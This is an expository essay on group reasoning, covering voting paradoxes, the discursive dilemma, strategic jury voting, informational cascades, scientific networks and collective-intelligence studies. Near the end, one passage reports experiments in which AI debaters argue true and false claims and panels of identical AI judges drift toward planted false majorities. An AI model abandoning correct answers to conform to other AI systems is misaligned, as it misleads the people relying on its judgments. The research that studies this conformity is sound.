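Most voting reformers would give up the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that the group's ranking of two options depends only on how members rank those two. Suppose each member of a committee of five gives each option one point for every option they rank below it. The group ranks the options by total points, so its ranking cannot be circular. But if three members rank the options x, y, z and two rank them y, x, z, then x beats y by 8 points to 7. If those two members then move z above x, the group prefers y to x by 7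 points to 6, although nobody has changed their mind about x and y.

Another way to avoid this problem is to use more information than rankings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes Amartya Sen's argument that a planner may sometimes justifiably compare how much different people gain or lose. Arrow thought such comparisons were meaningless.

In *Limits on Power and Rationality*, Sandroni and Katz study rules that assign each choice to one member, who decides it for everybody. They find that under these rules the group's choices can be orderly even when every individual's choices are anomalous.

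### The discursive dilemma

Groups can also contradict themselves about facts. *Individual Rationality Needn't Generalize to Rational Consensus* summarizes a 2002 paper by the philosopher Philip Pettit on what he calls the discursive dilemma. Three judges must decide whether a defendant broke a contract. Under the law, the defendant broke it if (a) the contract forbade a certain action and (b) the defendant took that action.

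| | Contract forbade it (a) | Defendant did it (b) | Breach of contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge reasons correctly, yet the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Teaching the judges logic would not help and could even cause this inconsistency. If Judge 2 had misunderstood the law and voted for breach despite rejecting (b), the majority would have said yes in all three columns, and correcting the mistake would have made the majority's positions inconsistent.

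The dilemma arises when a majority of the court accepts each premise but only a minority accepts both. The defendant then loses if the court votes on the premises and infers the verdict, but wins if it votes on the verdict directly.

The contradiction arises because "the majority" is a different set of judges each time, which led one reader of the summary to object that there is no paradox. A group that only needs a verdict can ignore the contradiction, but Pettit argues that some groups can't. An awards panel or a committee of experts has to give reasons for its recommendation, and a political movement may lose members if its positions don't fit together.

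Pettit and the philosopher Christian List proved that no voting rule can meet four conditions at once when the propositions are linked like the judges' premises and verdict. The rule would have to work for any set of consistent individual judgments, give every member's vote equal weight, treat every proposition in the same way, and always produce consistent group judgments.

Another reader suggested using probabilities instead of yes and no. Suppose each judge assigns a probability of 0.9 to every "yes" in the table's premises and 0.1 to every "no", and treats the premises as independent. Judge 1 then gives breach a probability of 0.81 and the other two give it 0.09 each, so the average across all three is 0.33. If the court instead averages the judges' probabilities for each premise first, it gets 0.63 for both premises, and multiplying these gives 0.40. The results still differ, but the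 contradiction is much milder, and breach is unlikely under both procedures.

None of this shows which verdict is correct. Suppose the defendant did break the contract, and each judge is right about each premise with the same probability, independently of everything else. The table compares the two procedures.

| Each judge's accuracy on each premise | Court is right if it votes on premises | Court is right if it votes on the verdict | Court contradicts itself |
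|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 42.0% | 29.5% | 12.4% |
| 0.7 | 61.5% | 48.5% | 13.0% |
| 0.8 | 80.3% | 70.5% | 9.8% |
| 0.9 | 94.5% | 90.5% | 3.9% |

When the judges improve from 0.6 to 0.7, the court contradicts itself slightly more often but becomes far more accurate under both procedures. In this case the contradictions are a poor guide to how well the court is doing. (If the defendant did not break the contract, voting directly on the verdict is the more accurate procedure.)

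### Jurors who think about when their vote matters

Better reasoning can also make a group less accurate in at least one way. Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that voters are sincere, meaning they vote for the option their own evidence favours. Austen-Smith and Banks found in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* that, in their model, voting this way is not rational for everyone, even when all the voters want the same outcome. A vote changes the result only when the other votes are split in a particular way, so rational voters consider what they could infer about the facts from that split.

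*Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) applies this idea to juries that convict only by unanimous vote and otherwise acquit. Suppose the defendant is as likely to be guilty as innocent, and each of twelve jurors privately sees one piece of evidence that points the right way 80% of the time. Each juror wants to convict only if guilt is at least 90% likely.

A juror whose evidence points to innocence affects the verdict only if the other eleven all vote to convict, because otherwise the defendant goes free anyway. If the other jurors are voting sincerely, eleven pieces of evidence point to guilt and only hers points to innocence. Each piece changes the odds by a factor of four, so after hers cancels one of the others, the odds of guilt are 4¹⁰ to 1, or more than a million to one, and she should ignore her own evidence and vote to convict.

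Every juror can reason this way, but if they all always voted to convict, no juror could learn anything from the others' votes. With these numbers, jurors whose evidence points to innocence vote to convict 58% of the time in the model's Nash equilibrium, where no juror can do better by changing only their own vote. At that rate, if such a juror's vote is decisive, they believe guilt is exactly 90% likely, so either vote is reasonable.

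| Voting rule | How jurors vote | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 must convict | Sincerely | 4 in a billion | 93% |
| All 12 must convict | Strategically | 0.7% | 65% |
| 7 of 12 must convict | Sincerely | 0.4% | 2% |

Under the unanimity rule, strategic jurors convict far more innocent people than sincere jurors do, even though the rule's main purpose is to prevent wrongful convictions. Requiring only seven of twelve votes leads to fewer wrongful convictions and fewer wrongful acquittals. Under that rule, a juror's vote decides the case only when the others split six to five, so her own evidence still matters and sincere voting is rational.

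Feddersen and Pesendorfer also showed that adding jurors can make wrongful convictions more likely when the verdict must be unanimous. In this example the rate is 0.5% with six jurors and 0.7% with twelve, and it approaches 0.8% as the jury grows. Under the other rules they studied, which require some fixed share of the votes, the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the jury grows.

By the jurors' own standards, strategic voting is an improvement, so they would not do better to reason less. Someone who convicts only at 90% certainty treats a wrongful conviction as nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. If a wrongful acquittal counts as 1 and a wrongful conviction as 9, then over 100 trials of innocent defendants and 100 of guilty ones, the sincere jury's errors add up to 93 and the strategic jury's to about 72. *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information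 Aggregation* (McLennan, 1998) shows more generally that when voters want the same thing, a jury theorem for sincere voters also has a version for strategic ones. The harm to innocent defendants comes from combining strategic voting with a rule that works badly with it.

### Do real jurors vote like this?

*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested the model in the laboratory, varying the jury's size (three or six members), the voting rule (majority or unanimity), and whether jurors could deliberate first. Under unanimity, a large fraction of jurors voted to convict even when their private information pointed to innocence, roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted. But juries' verdicts fitted the theory less well, and unanimous juries produced fewer wrongful convictions than majority juries did. The experiment is therefore good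 evidence that people vote strategically, but much weaker evidence that unanimity makes wrongful convictions more likely.

The model also leaves out two features of real trials, mistrials and conversation among jurors, which Coughlan (2000) added in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*. If a split jury leads to a mistrial, a juror's vote also decides the outcome when the other eleven vote to acquit, because a vote to convict would prevent acquittal. A juror who considers both situations has less reason to ignore her own evidence. If jurors can talk, they can share what they know and then vote on all the evidence. In each case, Coughlan found that sincere voting is an equilibrium under fairly general conditions, and that unanimity then produces fewer errors than any other rule.

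Talking works best when jurors agree on how much proof they need. Suppose two members of a three-person jury require 90% certainty to convict, and the third, whose evidence points to innocence, requires only 70%. If the other two both have evidence of guilt, the three pieces of evidence together make guilt 80% likely. If she reports her evidence honestly, they acquit, although she would prefer to convict. If she lies and they believe her, they think guilt is about 98% likely and convict. Her lie changes the verdict only in this situation, so she has good reason to tell it, and the others therefore have good reason to doubt her.

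Deimen, Ketelaar and Le Quement (2013), in *Consistency and Communication in Committees*, describe this limit as an impossibility result that Coughlan proved for the classical model. They changed the model to account for whether members' pieces of information are consistent with one another. In many cases, members could then share everything honestly and vote sincerely, even when they might still disagree afterwards.

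Deliberation can also make the choice of voting rule matter less. Gerardi and Yariv, in *Deliberative Voting*, show that when jurors can talk before voting, many rules that don't require unanimity allow the same set of outcomes. The exact threshold doesn't matter to a juror who knows that the majority will follow the shared evidence. Unanimity is different because one juror can block a verdict. Feddersen also told Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, that unanimity seems to promote discussion less well than some people had thought.

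## When good reasoners learn from one another too quickly

People decide one after another more often than they decide all at once, as jurors do in a secret ballot. Those who decide later can see what the earlier ones chose. A council considering speed cameras will look at what neighbouring towns did, and it is right to, because those towns had evidence of their own. But if many councils in a row reason this way, their decisions can end up using the evidence of only the first two or three.

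### How a cascade starts

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) named this pattern an informational cascade in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. In a cascade, people do best to copy those before them, whatever their own evidence shows.

Suppose speed cameras either work or don't, and both are initially equally likely. Each town runs a small trial, which gives the correct result two-thirds of the time, independently of the other trials. The towns then decide in turn whether to install cameras. Each can see the earlier towns' decisions but not their trial results. A favourable result is twice as likely if cameras work as if they don't, so by Bayes' rule it doubles the odds that they work, and an unfavourable result halves them. A town with even odds tosses a coin.

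- **Ashton** goes first and gets a favourable result. Its odds go from 1 to 1 to 2 to 1, and it installs cameras.
- **Burley** sees Ashton's cameras, infers the favourable result, and starts from 2 to 1. With a favourable result of its own it reaches 4 to 1 and installs cameras. With an unfavourable one it is back at even odds and tosses a coin, which in this case comes up for cameras.
- **Corby** sees cameras in both towns but can't tell whether Burley tossed a coin. If cameras work, Burley installs them with probability 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6. If they don't, it does so with probability 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. Burley's decision therefore multiplies the odds by only 1.25, to 2.5 to 1. An unfavourable trial in Corby would cut them to 1.25 to 1, which still favours cameras, so Corby installs them whatever its trial found.
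- **Denton** knows that Corby would have installed cameras anyway and learns nothing from its decision. Denton is in exactly Corby's position and does the same, as does every later town.

Two rejections in a row likewise start a cascade against cameras. If Ashton and Burley choose differently, their decisions cancel out and Corby decides as if it were first. That happens only 2 times in 9, so the chance that ten towns decide without starting a cascade is about 1 in 1,800.

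The odds that the cascade is right are also 2.5 to 1, so it is right 71% of the time. In general, if each trial is right with probability p, the cascade is right with probability p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)]. The table compares this with the accuracy of a secret ballot in which each of eleven towns votes according to its own trial.

| Accuracy of each trial | Accuracy of towns late in the line | Accuracy of a majority of 11 in a secret ballot |
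|---|---|---|
| 60% | 63% | 75% |
| 67% | 71% | 88% |
| 70% | 75% | 92% |
| 80% | 86% | 99% |

A thousand more towns would not make the late ones any more accurate, because once the cascade starts, every town makes the same choice and their errors are perfectly correlated. If the towns published their trial results and not just their decisions, late towns would almost always be right. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, calculate that people who see only decisions get less than half of what they could gain from pooling everybody's evidence. In the example, the towns get about a seventh, because accuracy rises by 5 points out of a possible 33.

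The loss depends on how coarse the decisions are. A yes-or-no decision doesn't show how strong a town's evidence was. If each town announced a probability instead, a contrary trial would shift the number a little, later towns could infer the trial's result from the change, and cascades would not normally form.

### Improving one reasoner can hurt the rest

Making everyone's trials more accurate makes the cascade more accurate, as the table shows, but improving only one town's trial can make it less accurate. Suppose Ashton's trial is right 68% of the time and everybody else's is right 67% of the time. If Burley's result conflicts with Ashton's decision, Burley now copies Ashton instead of tossing a coin, because Ashton's evidence is slightly stronger. Burley therefore always copies Ashton, as does every town after it, so the whole line is right 68% of the time.

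If Ashton's trial is slightly worse than the others, at 65%, Burley trusts its own result when the two conflict. The first two towns' decisions then both reveal their trial results, and late towns are right about 76% of the time. Improving Ashton's trial by 3 points therefore lowers every late town's accuracy by about 8 points. Late towns get back to 76% only when Ashton is right 76% of the time.

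Some courts seem to have understood the problem long ago. According to the Talmud, judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, and US Navy courts still use a similar order. Overconfidence can also help. If Burley wrongly thinks its own trial is a little better than Ashton's, and the other towns know that it is not, Burley again follows its own result when the two trials conflict. Late towns are then right 76% of the time instead of 71%, and Burley is no worse off, because either choice was equally likely to be right.

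A public report can do the same damage as a good first mover. If the government publishes a national study with 68% accuracy before Ashton decides, every town follows the study. But Bikhchandani and colleagues prove that once a cascade has started, more public information is always welcome. Even after a thousand towns have joined a cascade, the odds that their choice is right are only 2.5 to 1. One published trial with an unfavourable result cuts those odds to 1.25 to 1, and the next town goes by its own trial again. With private signals that are right 75% of the time, they calculate that the thousandth person is in the correct cascade with probability 0.81 if there are no public signals, 0.86 if there is one on average along the way, and 0.98 if there are ten.

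### Do people follow the crowd in the laboratory?

The economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt ran the standard test in 1997. One urn held two black balls for every white one, and another held the reverse. The experimenter picked an urn at random. Participants took turns drawing a ball in private and guessing the urn aloud, and earned money for a right guess. Cascades formed much as the theory predicted. But when a participant's own ball conflicted with the evidence as a whole, 26% went with their own ball.

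With only six people in a line, it is hard to tell whether a cascade would have lasted. In *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues ran the same game with 20 or 40 people in a line, mostly students at two Californian universities. According to the theory, a cascade should have started and lasted in almost all of their 322 sequences, but one lasted to the end in only 25. In the sequences of 40 with the weakest signals (right 5 times in 9), an average of seven or eight cascades formed and collapsed per sequence.

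In 84% of cascade breaks, the person who broke the cascade had drawn a ball that contradicted it, so later players could learn something from the break. Groups switched to the wrong urn after less than 6% of breaks in correct cascades, and to the right urn after more than 21% of breaks in wrong ones. Goeree and colleagues explain this with a model in which people make mistakes, but make them less often when they have more to lose. In that model every choice is at least slightly informative and the group's belief eventually converges on the truth, whereas a line of perfect reasoners gets stuck in a cascade.

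Other researchers doubt that people in these experiments use Bayes' rule at all. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, found that the rule of following one's own signal explained their data much better than Bayes' rule did. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 experiments and found that when people would have earned more by following others against their own signal, most of them didn't. The average player went against her own signal only when the odds that it was wrong were above 2 to 1, although anything above 1 to 1 should have been enough. The exact threshold is uncertain because Weizsäcker estimated the accuracy of the signals from the data instead of using the true values, but the other studies also found that people rely too much on their own signals.

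People copy others less than would be best for themselves, which benefits those who decide later. For example, when professional traders had to choose between starting a cascade and trusting their own signal, they trusted their signal 51% of the time, compared with 39% for students. The traders earned about as much as the students and fell into fewer wrong cascades.

### Independent thinking as cooperation

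Rich and Liu are sceptical when someone credits a group's success to its members' irrationality, and they use cascades as their main example. They think it would be an odd coincidence if people's mistakes regularly helped everybody else. They suggest that a person who sticks to her own evidence may be cooperating, in the sense of the prisoner's dilemma.

In a simulation, ten people played the urn game. Players broke ties by following their own evidence instead of flipping a coin, which made everyone somewhat more accurate than in the towns example. The third person has the most influence. She can guess from all the evidence or report her own ball so the others can learn from it.

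| Position in line | 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 and 6 | 7 and 8 | 9 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third person uses all the evidence | 67% | 74% | 74% | 77% | 79% | 79% |
| Third person reports her own ball | 67% | 67% | 74% | 79% | 81% | 82% |

The third person loses 7 points by reporting her own ball, while six later people gain 2 or 3 points each. If the same group plays many rounds and everyone is equally likely to be third, each person is better off when all cooperate than when nobody does. The average benefit is 1.57 points per round with Rich and Liu's rounded gain of 3 points, or about 1 point with the 2.3-point average gain from their own simulation. But someone who never cooperates while the others do gains even more, 2.57 points per round with the rounded figure, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation can be rational in repeated games, because people who don't cooperate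 may lose the cooperation of others.

This is a plausible account of a reading group or an online forum where people meet repeatedly. It is less clear that it explains the laboratory results, and Rich and Liu present it as a research programme, not a finding. People may instead simply trust their own eyes more than strangers' guesses. One test is to look at the last person in the line, who helps nobody by reporting her own ball. If she reports it as often as the third person does, cooperation probably isn't the reason.

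### Scientists who share every result

In a cascade, people see each other's choices but not the evidence behind them. Sharing all the evidence would fix that, but it can cause other problems when the group's choices also determine which evidence it collects.

Suppose a standard treatment cures 50% of patients, and a new one cures either 60% or 40%. Dr Ahmed thinks it 60% likely that the new treatment is the better one, and Dr Brown thinks it 75% likely. The new treatment is better, but Ahmed tries it on ten patients and cures only three. Each cure multiplies the odds in its favour by 1.5 and each failure divides them by 1.5, so three cures and seven failures divide them by about 5. Ahmed's confidence falls to 23%. If Ahmed shares the result, Brown's falls to 37%. Both then use the standard treatment, so nobody collects more evidence on the new one and they never learn that it is better,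 although neither has made a mistake in reasoning. If Brown had not heard about Ahmed's patients, he would have tried the new treatment himself and probably found that it works.

Kevin Zollman, one of the three philosophers who defended the independence thesis, simulated communities of this kind in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007). When each scientist shared results with only a few neighbours, the community settled on the better option more often than when everyone shared with everyone, though it took longer. In a 2010 paper, *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, he found that stubborn initial opinions can have the same benefit, because they keep the less popular option in use for a while. But stubborn scientists who also share little do badly, since they may never agree. He uses research on stomach ulcers to illustrate the danger of dropping an option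 too early. In 1954 a large study failed to find bacteria in the stomach, and most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. The idea returned about thirty years later and proved correct.

In reply, Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor reran the model with a wider range of settings in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017). They found that sharing less helped only when the problem was hard, meaning that there were few scientists, small samples, or options that were nearly equally good. On easier problems, a fully connected community was about as reliable, and faster. Ahmed's chance of being put off an effective treatment by bad luck falls from 17% with ten patients to under 2% with a hundred, so sharing the results of the larger trial does no harm. For most purposes, then, collecting larger samples is a better remedy than limiting what scientists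 share.

### Both halves of the independence thesis

Mayo-Wilson and colleagues prove the independence thesis with a general model of the same kind. Scientists repeatedly choose among several options, such as theories to test, and see their own results and their neighbours'. A method counts as good if the probability that a scientist using it chooses the best option approaches 1 over time. They ask whether a method that is good for a scientist working alone is also good for a group.

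To show that it need not be, they describe a scientist who usually picks the option that has done best so far and sometimes experiments with another. In round n she experiments with probability 1/n if she works alone, and 1/n² if she has one colleague. The lower rate makes some sense, because a colleague brings in more evidence. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so a lone scientist tries every option infinitely often and eventually learns which is best. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 2, so a pair may stop experimenting for good. If the better option has yielded nothing in the first ten rounds and the worse one has yielded something, the chance that neither scientist ever tries the better option again is at least (10/11)², or 83%.

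Conversely, a group can find the truth even when every member uses a method that would fail in isolation. Suppose each scientist has a favourite theory, which she always tests if it looks best and otherwise tests with probability 1/n. Working alone, she starts with her favourite and never tries anything else, so she never discovers that another theory is better. In a group where every theory has at least one such supporter, someone always keeps testing the best theory. Her neighbours see the results and start to choose it too, and their neighbours then learn from them.

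Individual and group success are more closely linked under a stricter standard. Some methods lead a scientist to the best option whatever her colleagues do, and a group in which every scientist uses such a method always succeeds. A group can also succeed without such methods, as the group of stubborn supporters does even when outsiders join it. A method that works whatever others do is therefore safe to recommend to everyone, while one that works only in isolation may not be. These results all concern the very long run, so they may be of little help to a committee that must decide within days.

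### When everyone hears the same announcement

In *Social Value of Public Information* (2002), the economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin studied people who act at the same time and want to be close both to the truth and to what others do. An investor, for example, cares what a company is worth and what other investors think it is worth. Everyone sees one public signal, and each person also has a private one. Because the public signal also helps people predict each other, they give it more weight than its accuracy justifies.

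Measure a signal's precision as 1 divided by the variance of its error, and call the public signal's precision α and each private signal's β. If r, between 0 and 1, is the importance of matching others, people in equilibrium weight the public signal by α and their private signal by only β(1 − r). Their average squared error is then

(α + β(1 − r)²) / (α + β(1 − r))²

With β = 1 and r = 0.75, a more precise public signal at first makes people less accurate:

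| Precision of the public signal | Average squared error of individuals |
|---|---|
| 0 (no signal) | 1.00 |
| 0.125 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.41 |

Some readers took this as an argument for central banks to say less. Lars Svensson, an economist and central banker, replied in a 2006 comment that the model mostly supports openness. Making a public signal more precise does harm only if the signal is at most one-eighth as precise as each person's private signal. A public signal at least as precise as the private ones is better than none for any value of r. Since a central bank's forecasts are rarely worse than a typical investor's own information, the harmful cases look unusual.

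Svensson's reply concerns the accuracy of individuals. Crowd accuracy can fall in far more ordinary conditions, even if nobody cares about matching anyone else. Suppose five committee members each have a private estimate with an error variance of 1, so that the average of their estimates has a variance of 0.2. Then all five read the same report, which also has an error variance of 1, and each sensibly gives it half the weight. Each member's error variance falls from 1 to 0.5, but the committee's rises from 0.2 to 0.3, because the report now has as much weight in the average as all five private estimates together. The report does harm only because of how the committee combines its information, since averaging the private estimates with the report as a sixth opinion would give a variance of 0.17.

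### Seeing other people's estimates

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and colleagues tested what happens when people see each other's guesses. They asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions about Switzerland, such as its population density, and had them answer each question five times. Between rounds, some students saw the others' answers, some saw the average, and some saw neither. The answers of students who saw either one grew more similar, but the crowd didn't become more accurate. The truth more often ended up at the edge of the range of answers, and the students grew more confident without good reason.

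Seeing other people's answers can make individuals more accurate on average without making the group more accurate. By the Diversity Prediction Theorem, if the variance of the guesses falls and the crowd's error stays the same, the average individual error must have fallen.

Whether the group gains depends on who changes their mind. Suppose four people guess 110, 120, 160 and 210 when the true value is 100. The table shows one round of revision under different rules.

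| What people do | New guesses | Crowd's error | Typical individual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep their first guesses | 110, 120, 160, 210 | 50 | 64 |
| All move 30% towards the others' average | 126, 132, 156, 186 | 50 | 55 |
| Move 10%, 20%, 40% and 50%, the most accurate moving least | 115, 128, 155, 170 | 42 | 47 |
| Three see only the person who said 210, and all move 30% | 140, 147, 175, 186 | 62 | 65 |

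Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola found both of the last two patterns in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (2017). They put more than 1,300 people into online groups of 40 to estimate things such as the number of calories in a meal. In networks where everyone had the same number of contacts, the groups' average estimates became more accurate, because people whose first guesses were better tended to revise them less. In networks where one person was connected to everybody, the group moved towards that person's guess, and its accuracy improved or not depending on whether that guess lay in the direction of the truth. Greater individual skill would therefore probably help a network with equal contacts if it also made people better at judging when to keep their own estimates. Unlike political opponents, the participants had no side to defend.

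### Talking it through

In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (2018), Joaquín Navajas and colleagues let people exchange reasons as well as numbers. At a live event in Buenos Aires, 5,180 people answered general-knowledge questions, such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is. Groups of five then discussed some of the questions and agreed on answers. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of all the independent guesses. Because the groups did not talk to one another, each could correct its members' mistakes without making the groups' remaining errors much more alike. Participants in a follow-up study reported sharing arguments rather than just averaging their guesses.

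In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 debate questions about ten scientific and technical developments that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft. Each debate had three short turns, with one copy defending a true statement and the other a false one. The 507 human participants were not experts, and about half began with a mistaken general belief about their topic. Reading a debate raised participants' accuracy from 41% to 58%. Accuracy stayed at about 50% among those who instead talked to a single AI system that argued for one answer, which could be the wrong one. The people who read debates had started ten points lower, so they had more room to improve, and they finished only nine points ahead.

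Pooling people's answers helped further. The majority vote's accuracy rose from 43% before the debate to 63% after it, and weighting votes by confidence raised these figures to 46% and 65%. Discussion in small groups after the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63% before the discussion and 62% after it. Perhaps everyone had read the same debate and had little to tell the others, whereas members of Navajas's groups shared things that no one else in their group knew.

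AI judges became less accurate after talking to each other in an experiment by Carro and colleagues, who built panels of three copies of one model, Claude Sonnet 4. They instructed some copies to start from a true belief and others from a false one. When the panel had to reach a consensus, its accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. For panels in which most copies had started from the true belief, accuracy fell from 93% to 82%. Copies in the minority changed their answer 54% of the time, compared with 5% for copies in the majority. Copies with the right answer changed it somewhat more often than copies with the wrong one, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

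Panels of seven judges from different models improved from 58% to 64% through discussion, while panels of seven copies fell from 51% to 48%. The mixed panels also had varied personas, such as different ages and backgrounds, so the experiment can't separate the effect of using different models from that of the personas. Increasing the panel size from three to seven made no reliable difference for either kind of panel. Because the researchers planted the false beliefs, the results are better evidence of how readily identical AI judges give way to a majority than of how often they would be wrong if left alone.

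## Whether groups of more able people perform better

A working group has to do many things, such as finding ideas, dividing up jobs, settling arguments and writing the report, whereas jurors, and towns deciding about speed cameras, face one yes-or-no question. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, put 699 people into 192 groups of two to five and reported that a group's general ability was only weakly linked to its members' intelligence. This is surprising, because intelligence seems useful for nearly all of a group's tasks.

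### A general factor for groups

Psychologists have known since 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and they call what the tests share general intelligence. Woolley and colleagues asked whether the same is true of groups. In their first study, 40 groups of three worked together for up to five hours. Each person took an intelligence test alone, and then the groups did five tasks and finished with a game of checkers against a computer.

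Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, though the average correlation between two tasks was only 0.28. The researchers used factor analysis to find the single score that best accounted for the differences between groups across all the tasks, and called it collective intelligence. The table shows how closely performance on each task followed this score and the members' own test scores.

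| Task | Correlation with the group factor | Correlation with members' average test score | Correlation with the best member's test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | 0.86 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Typing a text together | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Planning a shopping trip | 0.66 | −0.06 | −0.04 |
| Moral reasoning | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Brainstorming | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Checkers (not used to build the factor) | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

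The paper's best known figure is that one factor explains about 43% of the variance in group performance. This is the average of the squares of the first five correlations with the factor. With five unrelated tasks, the first factor would still explain at least 20%, so 43% is less impressive than it sounds. But it is in the usual range for individual intelligence tests (30% to 50%), and the next factor explained only 18%. In the second study, which had 152 groups of two to five people and a wider set of tasks, the figure was 44%.

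Across both studies, the factor correlated at 0.15 with the members' average intelligence and at 0.19 with the intelligence of the most intelligent member. A correlation of 0.15 means that average intelligence accounts for about 2% of the variation in the factor between groups. With 192 groups, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.01 to 0.29.

Social sensitivity, measured by how well people guessed others' mental states from photographs of their eyes, predicted the factor better (0.26). So did the proportion of women (0.23), mostly because the women scored higher on that test. Groups in which a few people did most of the talking scored lower (−0.41, from a subset of groups that wore devices recording who spoke). Cohesion, motivation and satisfaction didn't predict the factor.

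Meslec, Aggarwal and Curseu (2016), in *The Insensitive Ruins It All*, studied social sensitivity in 30 Dutch student groups. The least sensitive member's score correlated with the collective intelligence factor at 0.52, and the most sensitive member's at 0.41. They concluded that sensitive members can't make up for an insensitive one. But with only 30 groups, the difference between those two correlations could easily be due to chance.

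In the second study by Woolley and colleagues, intelligence also correlated less strongly with performance in groups than in individuals, but the samples were again too small to show reliably that the correlations differ. When 63 people did an architectural design task alone, intelligence correlated with their results at 0.33. When groups did the task, their members' average intelligence correlated with the results at 0.18.

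### The dispute over the factor

Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported nearly the opposite in *Smart groups of smart people* (2017). Across three studies with 106 groups, they found that individual intelligence accounted for around 80% of the differences in group intelligence. Neither turn-taking nor the number of women in a group helped predict group intelligence. They concluded that groups do have a general factor of intelligence, but that it is just the intelligence of their members.

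The two teams' figures of 2% and 80% differ partly because they used different tasks. Several of Bates and Gupta's, such as filling in missing letters, were close to ordinary intelligence test questions, while Woolley's groups also typed, planned shopping and discussed moral problems. The statistical methods probably mattered too. Bates and Gupta modelled what their group tests had in common, leaving out the noise in each, which makes a link look stronger than a plain correlation does.

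Credé and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, doubted that there was a general factor. They reanalysed six samples with 487 groups and concluded that the data did not show a single factor explaining much of the variation across a wide range of tasks. Some correlations between tasks were low or even negative. They also showed with simulations that differences between individual members can produce much of what looks like a common group factor.

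Part of this criticism would also count against individual intelligence. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, calculated that the group factor explains only about 30% of the variance in each task, using a stricter measure than the one that gave the 43% figure. But the general factor also explained 30% when 85 people took a short individual intelligence test, and few psychologists would conclude from this that individual intelligence doesn't exist.

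Rowe and colleagues collected 19 samples with 1,359 groups. Only five samples reported the correlation between members' average intelligence and the group factor, which ranged from −0.05 to 0.34 and averaged 0.19. The three samples from Woolley and her collaborators averaged 0.10, and the two from other researchers averaged 0.32. Woolley and her collaborators also reproduced the factor itself in every attempt, while every attempt by other researchers failed partly or completely. Bates and Gupta count as a partial failure because they found a factor but explained it differently. This pattern is worrying, although the independent studies had weaknesses of their own. One, which found no dominant factor in groups communicating online by text, used only three tasks.

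Rowe and colleagues also compared how well the group factor and members' average intelligence predict a group's results on a further task, such as a student project or a video game. The group factor correlated with these results at 0.26, and average intelligence at 0.06. But the second figure comes from five samples, and earlier meta-analyses of group performance found a correlation with average intelligence of about 0.28, with a much smaller margin of error. If the earlier figure is right, average intelligence predicts a group's results about as well as the group factor does.

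Woolley and her collaborators responded with more data in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), which combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and again found strong support for one general factor. The way a group worked together predicted the factor best, followed by the members' individual skill and then by who was in the group. Carnegie Mellon University's *Collective Intelligence Can Be Predicted and Quantified, New Study Finds* (2021) describes collaboration as about twice as important as individual skill.

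Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024) object in *High-performing teams* that all 22 studies came from Riedl's own team and used the same family of online tests, and that studies by other researchers, which mostly disagree, were left out. Nor does "twice as important" mean that skill matters little. Able people may collaborate better because of their ability, for example by noticing sooner who is good at what. Ability would then explain some of the effect attributed to collaboration.

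Both sides have since moved away from a single factor. Rowe, Hattie and Munro tested 29 student groups and found that two factors fitted the data better than one. Individual and collective intelligence both correlated with marks for group assignments, at 0.40 to 0.47. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, now favour a model in which collective intelligence emerges from a group's memory, attention and reasoning.

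### Pairs solving problems

The best recent evidence that ability matters comes from a Sydney study, *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2025). It randomly paired 210 psychology students, most of whom had never met their partner, and used three tasks chosen because they have one correct answer. Students picked the DVD player that best matched a customer's stated wishes, took a cognitive reflection test that included the bat-and-ball puzzle, and filled in the missing pieces of visual patterns. They worked alone and then with their partners, rating their confidence after each answer.

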